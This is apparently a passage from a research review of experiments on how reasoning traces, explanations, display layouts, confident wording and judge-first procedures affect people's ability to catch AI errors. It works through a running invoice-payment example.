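| | Palod and colleagues | Fernandes and colleagues | Lane and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people did | Judged whether an exam answer was right | Solved a logic problem with help | Passed or rejected an entry |
| Could they check it themselves? | Rarely | Often, with effort | Facts yes, promise no |
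| What they read | Raw trace, among other displays | Raw trace or summary | Written rationale |
| Effect of reading it | Accepted more right answers and as many wrong ones | Full trace lowered scores, summary didn't | Overruled fewer mistaken rejections |

The most plausible explanation is that people read the reasoning instead of doing their own checking. How much this hurts their accuracy depends on how well they would have checked on their own. Participants who couldn't solve an exam problem had no useful checking to give up, and they might pick up a clue from the reasoning. People who could solve many of the LSAT problems could miss more errors that they would otherwise have caught.

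Palod and colleagues provide a way to test this within one experiment, because participants said how well they knew each problem before seeing the model's answer. The table gives the share of correct judgments.

| What the participant said | Answer alone | Summary | Full trace | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I know the answer | 80.0% | 79.2% | 63.6% | 76.9% | 61.5% |
| I might solve it with more time | 47.4% | 51.8% | 61.7% | 61.0% | 64.0% |
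| I can't solve it | 46.7% | 57.0% | 58.9% | 51.2% | 56.7% |

Participants who couldn't solve the problem, or couldn't solve it quickly, judged better with a trace than without one, but those who said they knew the answer judged worse with one. A summary didn't harm the second group's judgment, and Fernandes and colleagues also found no harm from summaries. The two-sided explanation was as bad as the trace for the second group, possibly because it gave them reasons to doubt a judgment that was already correct.

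We'd expect this pattern if people read the reasoning instead of checking the answer, but the evidence is weak. Each display produced only about 200 judgments, and the table splits them three ways. The procedure also varied slightly, because participants who claimed to know an answer had to write it down before seeing the model's. Someone should repeat the comparison with several hundred people who can solve the problems and several hundred who can't.

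*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) offers more direct evidence that reading replaces checking. In this experiment on hospital rosters, eye tracking showed that explanations drew people's gaze away from the shift plan they needed to check. But people accepted about as many of the AI's suggestions as before, and were no more confident. Three participants never noticed the explanations. Looking at the source less doesn't always change the decision, at least when the suggestions are mostly sound or the explanations are easy to overlook.

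#### How hard it is to check

Whether people check a model's reasoning depends partly on how much work the reasoning saves them. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes Helena Vasconcelos's research on this. In an earlier experiment, people could check an AI's reading comprehension answer either by reading the passage or by studying the AI's summary and explanation. The two methods were equally hard, and people tended to accept the answer without using either. Vasconcelos argues that people engage with an explanation when it is simpler than the task.

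The sum on the invoice passes this test. A reviewer can multiply 26 by 95 in seconds, and a trace that shows the multiplication saves them from looking up the quantity and price. A trace with several paragraphs on whether a contract clause covers late delivery fails the test, because following the argument takes about as long as reading the clause.

The competition results fit this too. Lane and colleagues divided the reasons for rejecting an entry into objective criteria, which rest on measurable facts, and subjective ones, which rest on judgment. The rationale made no significant difference to how often evaluators followed the model on objective criteria, but on subjective criteria they followed it 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale. Evaluators can check a fact against the entry, but they have nothing to check when the model claims that an idea isn't original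 enough.

Mouse tracking from the same experiment suggests that a checkable reason can even encourage disagreement. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked through its advice more often were more likely to overrule it, especially when it came with a rationale. Perhaps the rationale gave them a specific claim to test. But evaluators who already doubted the recommendation may have clicked more, so the clicking may not have caused the disagreement.

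#### What expertise adds

Some evidence from medicine suggests that professionals are harder to persuade. DHInsights, a health technology publication, describes a study in which an AI explained its readings of skin conditions. Some explanations were plausible but wrong, and relied on features that were hard to see in the picture. These convinced people without medical training. Trained clinicians were much better at resisting them when they conflicted with their own judgment, and more often used the explanations to question their own thinking.

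Lane and colleagues found no such protection. Their evaluators included 72 experts, who worked for MIT Solve, funded it or reviewed for it, and the rationales influenced them about as much as they did the 156 community volunteers. The two findings are compatible if expertise helps only where it lets people check what the model says. A dermatologist can see from the picture that a mole's border is regular, but an experienced judge of start-ups can't see in the same way that a venture will fail, and may find a well-written reason as hard to dismiss as anyone else does. It also matters that Lane and colleagues defined expertise by affiliation with the programme, a much looser standard than a medical qualification.

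An experienced bookkeeper should therefore be fairly safe from a wrong sum in a model's reasoning if they check it, but they may be no better than a new colleague at resisting an argument that a supplier is trustworthy.

#### How much time people have

Time pressure is harder to assess, because none of the three experiments varied it. Lane and colleagues blame the heavy mental load of rapid screening for evaluators' reliance on rationales, which is reasonable because reading a finished argument is quicker than constructing one. But time pressure can't be the only cause. Fernandes and colleagues' participants spent an average of 43 minutes on the session with the answer alone and 51 minutes with the full trace, yet the group with the full trace did worse and reported no more effort. They evidently spent the extra time reading and chatting, which didn't improve their answers.

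When reviewers have a fixed amount of time per case, reading the trace leaves them less time to check the documents. If a finance clerk has three minutes for an invoice and the trace takes two to read, only one minute is left for the documents. In most experiments, people can take as long as they like, so they can read the trace and still do everything they would have done without it. These experiments may understate the harm to a busy reviewer.

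#### How large the effect usually is

Across a wider set of studies, adding an explanation changes average accuracy very little. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that written explanations made people rely somewhat more on an AI's predictions, but their accuracy was about the same as when they saw the predictions alone. This held regardless of how persuasive the explanations were, although there were early signs that the most persuasive ones did harm.

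In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, a barely statistically significant increase. When the AI's advice was wrong, people correctly overruled it 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% of the time with one. That gap could easily be due to chance. The results are compatible with anything from a 31% fall in the odds of a correct override to a 20% rise, so they can't rule out a moderate loss in error detection.

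Such results are easy to overstate. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes the history of one example, a paper by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues. In their study, people recovered from the model's errors 16.2% of the time when they read an explanation, compared with 37.5% when they saw the model's estimate of its chance of being right. The first version of the paper called this a "Persuasion Paradox". In August 2026, Cohen and colleagues replaced the title and reported that the differences among their four kinds of support fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). They now conclude that no single kind of support works best for every task.

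An average near zero can combine a gain for some reviewers with a loss for others, as the split by familiarity suggests. It can also miss a problem that appears only at realistic error rates. All of these effects on wrong answers come from experiments that included many of them, but an accounts agent may be wrong in one case out of 50. Someone who has just read 49 sound traces may give the 50th much less scrutiny than a participant who has seen frequent mistakes. Neither Palod and colleagues nor Fernandes and colleagues could observe this, because the models in their experiments were wrong half the time.

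## How layout, tone and certainty affect checking

In recent experiments, displays that let people go through a model's reasoning one step at a time, with the relevant figures alongside, helped them find planted errors. Coloured highlights and confident wording made people less likely to report an error. Participants in all these experiments could find the error from the page itself or from general knowledge, so the results apply to the swapped digits on the supplier's invoice but hardly at all to the broken chairs.

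### Six formats for the same problems

Lim and colleagues compared six formats with 50 participants recruited through university classes. GPT-5 answered 140 arithmetic, logic and factual questions in every format, and the researchers kept only the 27 it got right in all six. They then planted a single error in some of the solutions to nine of these questions. Participants had to point to the faulty step or say there was none.

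| Format | Voted most helpful | False alarms on sound solutions | Pointed to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% (2 of 26) | 95.5% (21 of 22) |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% (5 of 26) | 57.1% (12 of 21) |
| Series of subproblems | 22% | 20.8% (5 of 24) | 90.5% (19 of 21) |
| Filled-in template | 14% | 17.4% (4 of 23) | 52.2% (12 of 23) |
| Several attempts and a majority vote | 0% | 12.5% (13 of 104) | 73.2% (30 of 41) |
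| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% (3 of 24) | 60.0% (15 of 25) |

The last column covers only faulty solutions in which the participant picked out a step. In every format, participants raised a problem with 92% to 96% of the faulty solutions. The formats differed much more in how often participants found the error. The finance reviewer could hold the payment after noticing a problem, but would need to know which line is wrong to correct the amount.

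Plain steps did best on both measures, and the plan format, which got the most votes, did much worse. Their false alarm rates differ by only three responses, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about four times in ten. Chance alone would produce the gap in finding the faulty step only about once in 250 times, but one gap that large is less surprising when there are six formats to compare.

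People found errors in a series of subproblems almost as well as in plain steps, so the plan format's poor result doesn't mean that structure is bad in general. The errors planted in the plan format may also have been less clear to begin with. None of the 12 participants who found the faulty step in that format correctly identified the type of error, compared with 10 of 21 for plain steps.

The result for the direct answer means little, because a display with so few steps has few places to look for an error. Since every original answer was correct, the planted errors were also isolated mistakes in otherwise sound work. When a model misreads a problem, its later steps may all follow from the misreading, which could make the error harder to spot than a single edited line.

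### Displays that people can step through

The six formats came from different prompts, so they differed in wording and length as well as structure. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) changed only how the reasoning was presented. Each of the study's 125 undergraduates received ten worked solutions to school maths problems. Some students saw standard text, and others saw one of three interactive displays, which put the problem and a summary of its key figures beside the solution, gave each quantity its own colour, and had buttons for moving through the steps.

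| Display | Judged solutions correctly | Found the faulty step | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Accuracy was higher with all three interactive displays than with standard text, and the differences were statistically significant. For judging solutions, the effect sizes (r) ranged from 0.32 for the interactive text to 0.51 for the diagram, conventionally medium to large. The differences in time were not significant, nor were the differences in accuracy among the interactive displays.

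Nine of the ten solutions each student saw contained an error, so a student who rejected all ten would have scored 90%, better than the average in any group. The interactive displays could therefore have raised scores just by making students more suspicious. But suspicion alone wouldn't help students find the wrong step, and the displays improved their scores on that task by 13 to 19 points. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment provides very little evidence about false alarms.

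Zhou and colleagues also report an identical overall test statistic for accuracy, error location and time, which is almost certainly a mistake for at least two of them. Their conclusions are based mainly on the comparisons between individual displays, which have their own statistics.

### Preference and performance

The students performed best with the diagram and rated it highest for identifying errors and for overall satisfaction. In Lim and colleagues' experiment, preferences matched performance less closely. The plan format got 13 votes to plain steps' 11, a difference too small to mean much. But when asked which format made them most confident in deciding whether to trust the reasoning, 31 of the 50 participants chose either the plan or the subproblems, and four chose plain steps.

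Participants also chose the subproblem format most often as the one that helped them evaluate a solution critically, yet it had the highest false alarm rate of the six. Palod and colleagues' participants similarly liked the one-sided explanation best, although it led them to accept more wrong answers. To choose a display, a company could plant a few errors among real cases and count how many its reviewers find. This would be a much better test than asking reviewers which display they like, although the one they like may still be good.

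### Highlights that reassure

The displays that worked for Zhou and colleagues used colour, but colour did harm in another experiment. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models highlight the facts that an answer took from the question, in both the question and the answer. They asked 63 students to judge ten answers each, with at most two minutes per answer. Some students saw the highlights and others did not. Both groups' answers came from the same pool, in which half were wrong.

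| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 62.4 | 47.3 |
| Accepted right answers | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Accepted wrong answers | 27.8% | 45.2% |
| d′ | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| c | −0.11 | −0.45 |

The last two rows are calculated from the acceptance rates. The fall in c shows that the highlights made people more willing to accept an answer. The fall in d′ suggests that people also became slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, although a difference this small could be due to chance.

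Nguyen and colleagues point out that models are usually right, so highlights could still raise accuracy in normal use. On their figures, highlights add 5.7 points of accuracy on right answers and cost 17.4 points on wrong ones. If a share w of answers is wrong, overall accuracy rises when

5.7 × (1 − w) > 17.4 × w

which holds whenever w is below about 25%. A company whose model was wrong 5% of the time would therefore see its reviewers become faster and more accurate overall while they let through many more of the mistakes they were there to catch.

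The different tasks probably explain why colour helped in one experiment and hurt in the other. Zhou and colleagues' students had to name the faulty step, which gave them a reason to look at each one. Nguyen and colleagues asked only whether the answer was right, and they set a time limit. A reader in a hurry may take a highlight as a sign that the answer is right, but even an accurate highlight shows only where a fact came from, not whether the model used it properly.

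### Confident wording and stated certainty

Wording can discourage checking too. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture with a short description, a model's moral verdict on the situation, and the reasoning behind it. They left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. They also varied the tone with words such as "possibly" or "definitely".

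People reported an error 50.4% of the time when the wording was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. In the researchers' statistical model, confident wording multiplied the odds of reporting an error by about 0.61 (a coefficient of −0.49). The percentages appear to include reasoning that had no error in it, so part of the drop could be a fall in false alarms. But the effect was strongest when a step was missing, so confident wording probably also led people to miss some real errors.

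Reported trust barely changed, averaging 2.70 out of 7 with both neutral and confident wording. A company that surveyed its reviewers about their trust in the model would therefore not learn that they were reporting fewer errors.

The verdict also affected how people judged the reasoning. When the reasoning was intact, they reported an error in 4% of cases if the verdict matched the benchmark's label and in 27% if it didn't. A reviewer who already expects to pay an invoice may be similarly lenient toward the argument for paying it.

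*Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of stating certainty outright. Its 68 participants each checked six factual claims, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The reasoning ended with a sentence expressing certainty, one expressing doubt, or neither.

| | Accepted the model's answer |
|---|---|
| Sentence expressing certainty | 96% |
| No such sentence | 91% |
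| Sentence expressing doubt | 84% |
| Sound reasoning | 94% |
| Flawed reasoning | 86% |

One sentence with no information about the question shifted acceptance by 12 points, while a flaw in the reasoning shifted it by eight. But these figures don't measure how well people caught wrong answers. In Sun and colleagues' printed example, the flawed reasoning puts Miami in California but still reaches the right answer, so people who accepted that answer were correct. If the other questions worked the same way, the expression of doubt made people reject correct answers.

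The same experiment also varied when the reasoning appeared. Some participants saw it with the answer, some after a short delay, and some only if they pressed a button. Acceptance was 89%, 95% and 88%, and the differences were not significant. With only 22 or 23 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

In both experiments, the researchers chose the tone without regard to whether the reasoning was sound, so the tone could not help reviewers judge it. If a real model hedges more often when it is likely to be wrong, reviewers are right to pay attention to its hedges. But doubts can disappear partway through a trace. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a DeepSeek-R1 trace about baseball statistics in which some figures first appear with phrases like "but I'm not sure" and later appear as established facts. A reviewer who skipped to the end would find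 a confident claim and no sign of the earlier doubt.

### Making a step cheap to check

Helena Vasconcelos's paper *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) helps explain these results. It reports that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of getting the answer right.

A simple version of this idea is that a reviewer checks a step when

p × L > C

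where p is the chance the reviewer gives to an error, L is the loss from missing it, and C is the cost of checking. The swapped digits would cost the company $270. If the reviewer thinks there is a 2% chance of a mistake in the amount, checking is worth $5.40. Suppose the reviewer's time costs $60 an hour. Spending six minutes finding the quantity and price in other documents costs $6, so the reviewer skips the check. If the screen shows both figures beside the total, checking takes 30 seconds and costs 50 cents, so the reviewer does it.

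Confident wording lowers p, the reviewer's estimate of the chance of a mistake, without changing the cost of checking. If p falls to 0.1%, the check seems worth only 27 cents, and the reviewer skips it even with the better layout. Highlights can encourage checking by making facts easier to trace, but they can also discourage it by making an answer look more reliable.

Software can further reduce the work of checking by marking suspect steps. *When the Chain Breaks* presents a display that does this and uses arrows to show which later steps depend on each error. In a test on 13 traces, its detector found 80% of the faulty sentences, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were faulty. The flags would leave a reviewer far fewer sentences to examine, but an error without a flag might look safer than it would in plain text. The 16 people who tried the display rated it highly, but the researchers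 didn't compare it with plain text, so we don't know whether it helped them find more errors.

### Why layout can't reveal the broken chairs

A good layout would expose the swapped digits but not the disputed delivery, and some features could make both problems harder to notice.

| What the screen adds | Effect on the swapped digits | Effect on the broken chairs |
|---|---|---|
| The line "26 × $95 = $2,740", with the quantity and price beside it | The reviewer can find the mistake in seconds | None, because the dispute isn't in the files |
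| Matching highlights on the trace and its sources | The wrong total looks confirmed, because the invoice also says $2,740 | The delivery looks confirmed, because the record also says 26 chairs |
| A sentence expressing certainty about the payment | The reviewer is less likely to do the sum | The reviewer is less likely to question the delivery |

People struggle to notice omissions even when they have the information they need. Park and colleagues' participants could have worked out a missing step from the picture and description, but they reported an error in only 39.4% of these cases, compared with 69.0% of cases with a contradiction and 66.3% of cases with an invented detail. They also reported an error in 15.5% of cases where the reasoning was intact, so some of the 39.4% were probably lucky guesses.

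An AI checker can do better if its instructions explain what to look for. When Park and colleagues gave a model definitions of the three kinds of error, it caught 79% of the missing steps, up from 31% when asked a general question, without raising more false alarms. But those steps could be reconstructed from the case. A checker with only the company's files can't discover a phone call nobody recorded.

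Putting the delivery on its own line might still remind the reviewer of the call, or it might make the record look as if it needs no more checking. None of these experiments tested either possibility, because none gave participants a relevant fact that the model lacked. If the company owes only for the 17 usable chairs and the delivery charge, the correct payment is $1,675. A reviewer who finds the swapped digits but forgets the call will approve $2,530, which is $855 too much.

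## Judging first and seeing the model's reasoning afterwards

Under independent-first judgment, the reviewer records a judgment before seeing the model's answer or reasoning. If the reviewer decides what the company owes before seeing "Pay $2,800", that figure can't pull the decision towards it, and the model's reasoning hasn't yet drawn attention away from the phone call. In experiments, people who judged first have accepted fewer of an AI's mistakes. In two of those experiments, they also seem to have rejected more of its good advice, and their decisions were about as accurate overall as other participants'.

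### How the procedure works

| Step | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The invoice, purchase order, delivery record and bank details | Pay $1,675. The supplier's total is wrong, and the warehouse phoned about nine broken chairs. 90% sure. |
| 2 | The model's answer, "Pay $2,800" | No change |
| 3 | The model's reasoning | No change. The trace copies the wrong total and doesn't mention damage. |

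The first entry needs an amount because a reviewer who wrote only "hold" could later move from $1,675 to $2,530, forgetting the broken chairs, and the log would have no record of the change. The confidence figure helps readers of the log tell a guess from a firm conclusion.

The written reasons mainly protect the reviewer's private information. After reading the trace, the reviewer can look back at the note about the warehouse and see that the trace doesn't address it. This is plausible, but none of the experiments below tested it.

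Experiments usually show reviewers the model's answer and reasoning together, so either could have caused a change of verdict. Showing them in separate steps reveals which one did. The order also matters because a trace usually reveals the answer, so hiding only the answer, as the LSAT experiment did for its full-trace group, isn't enough. Fernandes and colleagues recommend asking people for their own reasoning before showing them either.

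### Fewer mistakes accepted, and less good advice

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known early test. The researchers showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and swap it for one with a similar flavour. A simulated AI found the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggested swaps. Some people saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to decide first, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. Buçinca and colleagues call these three designs cognitive forcing functions because they push people to think before they take advice.

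When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time if they saw the suggestion immediately and 48% of the time with the forcing designs. They found the right ingredient 8% and 27% of the time, respectively. People with no AI found it 49% of the time on the same pictures, so even with the forcing designs, a wrong suggestion made people much less accurate.

Over all the pictures, though, the scores were almost identical (56% and 57%). Because a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, these figures imply that people did slightly worse with the forcing designs when the AI was right (about 67%, compared with 72%).

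The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. Waiting half a minute may help about as much as recording a verdict. If so, the benefit comes from having time to think. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking improved from 2% to 11% on the full task of finding the ingredient and choosing the best replacement. The others went from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

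Professionals behaved similarly. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars to check each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. The AI gave a percentage for every finding and put a red flag on those at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output from the start, and eight made a provisional diagnosis before seeing it.

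The flag had more influence on radiologists who saw it from the start. They reported 20% of the findings just below the AI's 60% confidence threshold for a flag and 48% of those just above it, although the AI was almost equally confident in both sets. Radiologists who had judged first reported 25% and 40%. The difference between the groups came mostly from minor findings. For flagged findings that could threaten the animal's life, the two groups reported 67% and 65%, which suggests that the radiologists were already checking such findings carefully.

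The table gives the share of correct decisions in both experiments. The X-ray figures cover only findings on which experts usually agree. The meal figures pool all three forcing designs, and those for when the AI was right are calculated above.

| | AI right, advice seen at once | AI right, judged first | AI wrong, advice seen at once | AI wrong, judged first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meals | 72% | 67% | 8% | 27% |
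| X-rays | 96% | 94% | 62% | 66% |

If the AI is wrong in a share w of cases, judging first improves overall accuracy on the meals when

19 × w > 5 × (1 − w)

which means that w has to be above about 21%. For the X-rays, the threshold is about 33%. These are rough figures, since several of the underlying differences are small enough to be chance.

An accounts agent with a 5% error rate is far below either threshold. On 1,000 invoices, using the meal figures, the company would catch nine or ten more wrong payments and delay 47 or 48 more correct ones. Using the X-ray figures, it would catch two more and delay 19 more. It would therefore delay between five and ten correct payments for each extra mistake it caught. This is worth doing if someone can clear a delayed payment in a few minutes and a wrong payment costs hundreds of dollars.

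### Physicians who diagnosed first

People who judge first can still benefit from good advice. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* (2025), Yin, Ngiam and colleagues had physicians diagnose cases while thinking aloud. Some received an AI's advice along with the clinical information, some received it after an initial diagnosis, and some received none. Those who made a diagnosis before seeing the advice were the most accurate, and their confidence matched their accuracy best. Those without advice did worst on both measures.

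The physicians who diagnosed first went through the clinical information more thoroughly, engaged more with the AI's rationale, and were better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. This is a better result than in the meal study, where people mostly became harder to convince. Thinking aloud may have contributed. All the physicians did it, so it can't explain the difference between the groups by itself, but a physician who has just talked through a diagnosis has probably thought harder than a clerk who types an amount to get to the next screen.

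Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) got a different result with 70 American physicians in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Each physician worked through up to six written cases in an hour with a customised version of GPT-4. The model gave its own diagnoses and could then produce a table that compared them with the physician's and criticised both. One group saw the model's analysis before answering, and the other wrote down their own answers before seeing it.

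| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians before any AI help | 75% |
| Physician first, then the model | 82% |
| Model first, then the physician | 85% |

The three-point gap between the last two rows could easily be due to chance. But physicians who saw the model first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient, and that difference was statistically significant.

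The model alone scored just under 90%, so anything that made the physicians agree with it more was likely to raise their scores. Judging first is less useful when the model is far better than the reviewer and both have the same facts. The trial gave physicians no facts that the model lacked, so it didn't test whether they would still use such facts after seeing its reasoning.

Another problem was that physicians who went first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case, and the model's analysis, which was meant to be independent, shifted towards those answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the chat included them and 3% of the time when it didn't. This kind of second opinion partly repeats the reviewer's own. The model can avoid this by finishing its answer before it receives the reviewer's verdict.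 An invoice agent already does this, because it writes its proposal before the reviewer opens the file.

Waiting can also do harm when the model has facts that people need. In *It Depends on the Timing*, teams made a decision about a new product, with the necessary information spread across their members. A chatbot supplied critical information in either the first or second half of the discussion, and teams that got it early made better decisions. If the agent has read a 90-page supply contract and the reviewer hasn't, it makes little sense to ask for the reviewer's verdict before they know what the contract says. The screen could show the relevant clauses in the first step and keep the proposed payment for the second.

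### Keeping the answer back altogether

A stricter version of the procedure never reveals the model's answer. Tian, Amin and Yin (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, tested a system that criticises the person's reasoning instead. Their 402 participants sorted houses into three price bands, using eight facts about each house. Everyone first chose a band, marked the facts they had relied on and rated their confidence. One group then saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, and another went through the critique. The rest either saw evidence for and against each band or worked without help.

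Suppose someone puts a house in the top band because of its living area and kitchen. The system calculates the probability of the top band from those two facts alone, then adds a third, such as the house's age. If this changes the probability by more than four percentage points, the system asks how the house's age affects the person's confidence. It shows its own figure and the pattern in past sales only after the person replies. It also asks about facts that weaken the person's case and presents the best argument for another band.

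| | Saw the recommendation | Went through the critique |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the AI when it was right | 80% | 72% |
| Matched the AI when it was wrong | 67% | 54% |
| Switched to the AI's band after first choosing another | 41% | 24% |

People who went through the critique avoided more of the AI's mistakes but also missed out on more of its correct predictions. In signal detection terms, sensitivity (d′) differed little, at 0.47 with the critique and 0.39 with the recommendation. The criterion differed much more, at −0.34 with the critique and −0.64 with the recommendation. So the critique mostly made people go along with the AI less. People who saw the recommendation were significantly more accurate than people who worked without help, but people who went through the critique were not.

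The critique reduced how often people matched wrong predictions, but only among those who knew something about the property market. Participants also found the critique more mentally demanding than the recommendation (3.9 versus 3.3 out of 5), and 75 of 102 said they would rather have had a plain recommendation. One wrote that the system "made me doubt my answers more".

A critique like this can't assess private information. The calculation uses only the eight facts in the database, so a reason outside them can't raise or lower any probability. A version for accounts could prompt the reviewer to reconsider in light of the delivery record or the purchase order, but never the phone call. Repeated questions about shared facts might even make the reviewer less sure of the one fact that mattered.

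Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava (2026), in *ReasonScaffold*, also hid the model's answer but showed its reasoning. Annotators labelled 500 remarks from conversations as positive, negative or neutral, and as expressing an opinion or not. They then read the model's step-by-step analysis of each remark and could change their labels. They changed only 0.74% of the sentiment labels and 1.05% of the opinion labels, yet agreement between annotators rose from 0.76 to 0.98 for sentiment and from 0.73 to 0.85 for opinion.

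The measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Such a small number of changes can raise kappa this much only if the annotators had very little to disagree about. Each pair of annotators gave two labels per remark, so changing 0.74% of the labels could settle disagreements on at most 1.48% of the remarks, or about seven out of 500. For this to raise kappa by 0.22, the disagreement expected by chance must have been at most 1.48% ÷ 0.22, or about 6.7%. Chance disagreement is that low only when roughly 96% of the remarks have the same label. On these figures, the average pair of annotators initially disagreed on no more than eight remarks.

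The low revision rate is therefore weak evidence about reviewers who face hard cases. The annotators also changed their labels in both directions, which Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava consider inconsistent with anchoring. But people who simply followed the model's reasoning would have done the same, because it would have leaned towards "positive" for some remarks and "negative" for others. The experiment didn't measure accuracy, and Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava acknowledge that the annotators may have come to share the model's biases.

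### Do first verdicts harden?

Asking for a verdict first could introduce a different bias. People discount facts that contradict a preference they already hold, even when they work alone, so a reviewer who has written "$1,675" might dismiss a good point in the model's reasoning.

The results from the veterinary radiologists seem at first to confirm this. The eight who judged first assessed 10,560 findings and changed their minds on 70. They revised only 5% of the findings on which the AI had disagreed with them. In the disagreements that remained, the AI was right roughly twice as often as the radiologists. It was correct on 94% of all findings and they were correct on 90%, and their answers differed on 11%. Exactly one side is right when the two disagree about whether a finding is present, so the AI alone must have been right on about 7.5% of all findings and the radiologists alone on about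 3.5%.

But most of this had nothing to do with judging first. The radiologists who saw the AI's flags from the start still disagreed with it on 9% of findings, and the same calculation shows that the AI was right in about two thirds of those cases as well. Committing to a diagnosis first added only about two percentage points of disagreement. Also, "right" here means that at least half of a panel of 10 to 13 radiologists had reported the finding, and Fogliato and colleagues deliberately chose X-rays that had divided the panel.

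Other people gave up their first verdicts much more readily. In the house price experiment, everyone chose a band before getting help, and those who disagreed with the recommendation switched to it 41% of the time. The physicians who diagnosed first in Everett and colleagues' trial changed their answers often, and usually for the better. Their scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. But 61 cases had full marks from the start and could not improve. Of the remaining 85 or so, about 60% did. Yin and colleagues' physicians provide the most direct evidence against the idea that committing to a verdict makes people resist advice. Those who had already committed to a diagnosis gained more from good advice that contradicted it than those who received the advice along with the case.

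The radiologists may have barely changed their judgments because their AI gave only a percentage and a flag, whereas GPT-4 set out evidence for and against each diagnosis. If written reasons make people more willing to change a first verdict, they can also lead people to abandon a correct one. In Chen and colleagues' hiring experiment, seeing the model's reasoning made participants rely less on their private information, even though they had all made a decision beforehand. Judging first therefore doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will still take the phone call into account after reading the trace.

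A company needs to know how often reviewers correct a wrong first verdict and how often they abandon a right one. None of these studies reports both rates. The finding that scores rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 comes close, but a score can rise because a physician added a sensible test to a diagnosis that was already correct. A company could calculate both rates from a log with an entry for each step, once someone had established the correct payments.

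### A second reviewer, or a closed file

A company can also keep one judgment independent by giving the case to a second reviewer who never sees the model's output. Suppose each reviewer misses 40% of wrong payments. If their misses are unrelated, only 16% will get past both. If both read the same traces and the traces mislead them on the same payments, the figure could stay close to 40%.

This works well for the swapped digits, which anyone with the invoice can find. It helps less with the broken chairs, because the warehouse manager phoned only one of the reviewers. The other would arrive at $2,530 in good faith. The two are then a small group in which only one member knows about the chairs, and they could easily settle on $2,530 unless they compare reasons as well as amounts.

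Breast screening has long relied on independent double reading, in which two radiologists each examine every mammogram. A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women compared this with a procedure in which AI software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. Most of these mammograms then went to one radiologist instead of two. Gommers and colleagues (January 2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report that the AI-supported procedure found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for double reading without AI, and raised no more false alarms.

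A second independent reader therefore doesn't always add more than a good machine, even in a field where second readers are standard. But the trial tested marks and scores, not written reasoning. A mark on an image shows the radiologist a place to examine, much as a highlighted sum shows the finance reviewer a figure to recalculate. It doesn't give reasons to believe the patient is healthy. The trial also compared two whole procedures, so it can't show how the radiologists would have done if they had recorded a verdict before seeing the marks.

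Another option is to store the reasoning for audit and let reviewers open it only when their verdict differs from the model's answer. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposals are wrong, and reviewers working alone object to half of these and to a tenth of the correct ones. They would open the reasoning for 25 + 95 = 120 proposals instead of all 1,000.

The drawback is that a reviewer with private information will usually disagree with the model, so the trace appears just when it can do the most harm. The reviewer has written $1,675 because of the phone call, and the software now presents several hundred words in favour of $2,800. It might help to let reviewers drop a recorded reason only if something in the trace answers it. Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava similarly told their annotators to change a label only if the reasoning showed them something they had missed or settled a borderline case. Under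 this rule, if the trace doesn't address the damage, the reviewer has no grounds for paying for the broken chairs.

### The cost in time

Judging first adds less time than one might expect, because reviewers have to study the case anyway. The radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray whether or not they judged first. The experiment had only 19 participants, some several times faster than others, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

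In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who judged each case before seeing the model's output took an average of 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who saw the output first, a difference that could be due to chance. Six physicians in the judge-first group hadn't always followed the instructions. Without them, that group's average was 723 seconds, about 15% longer than the other group's, a statistically significant difference.

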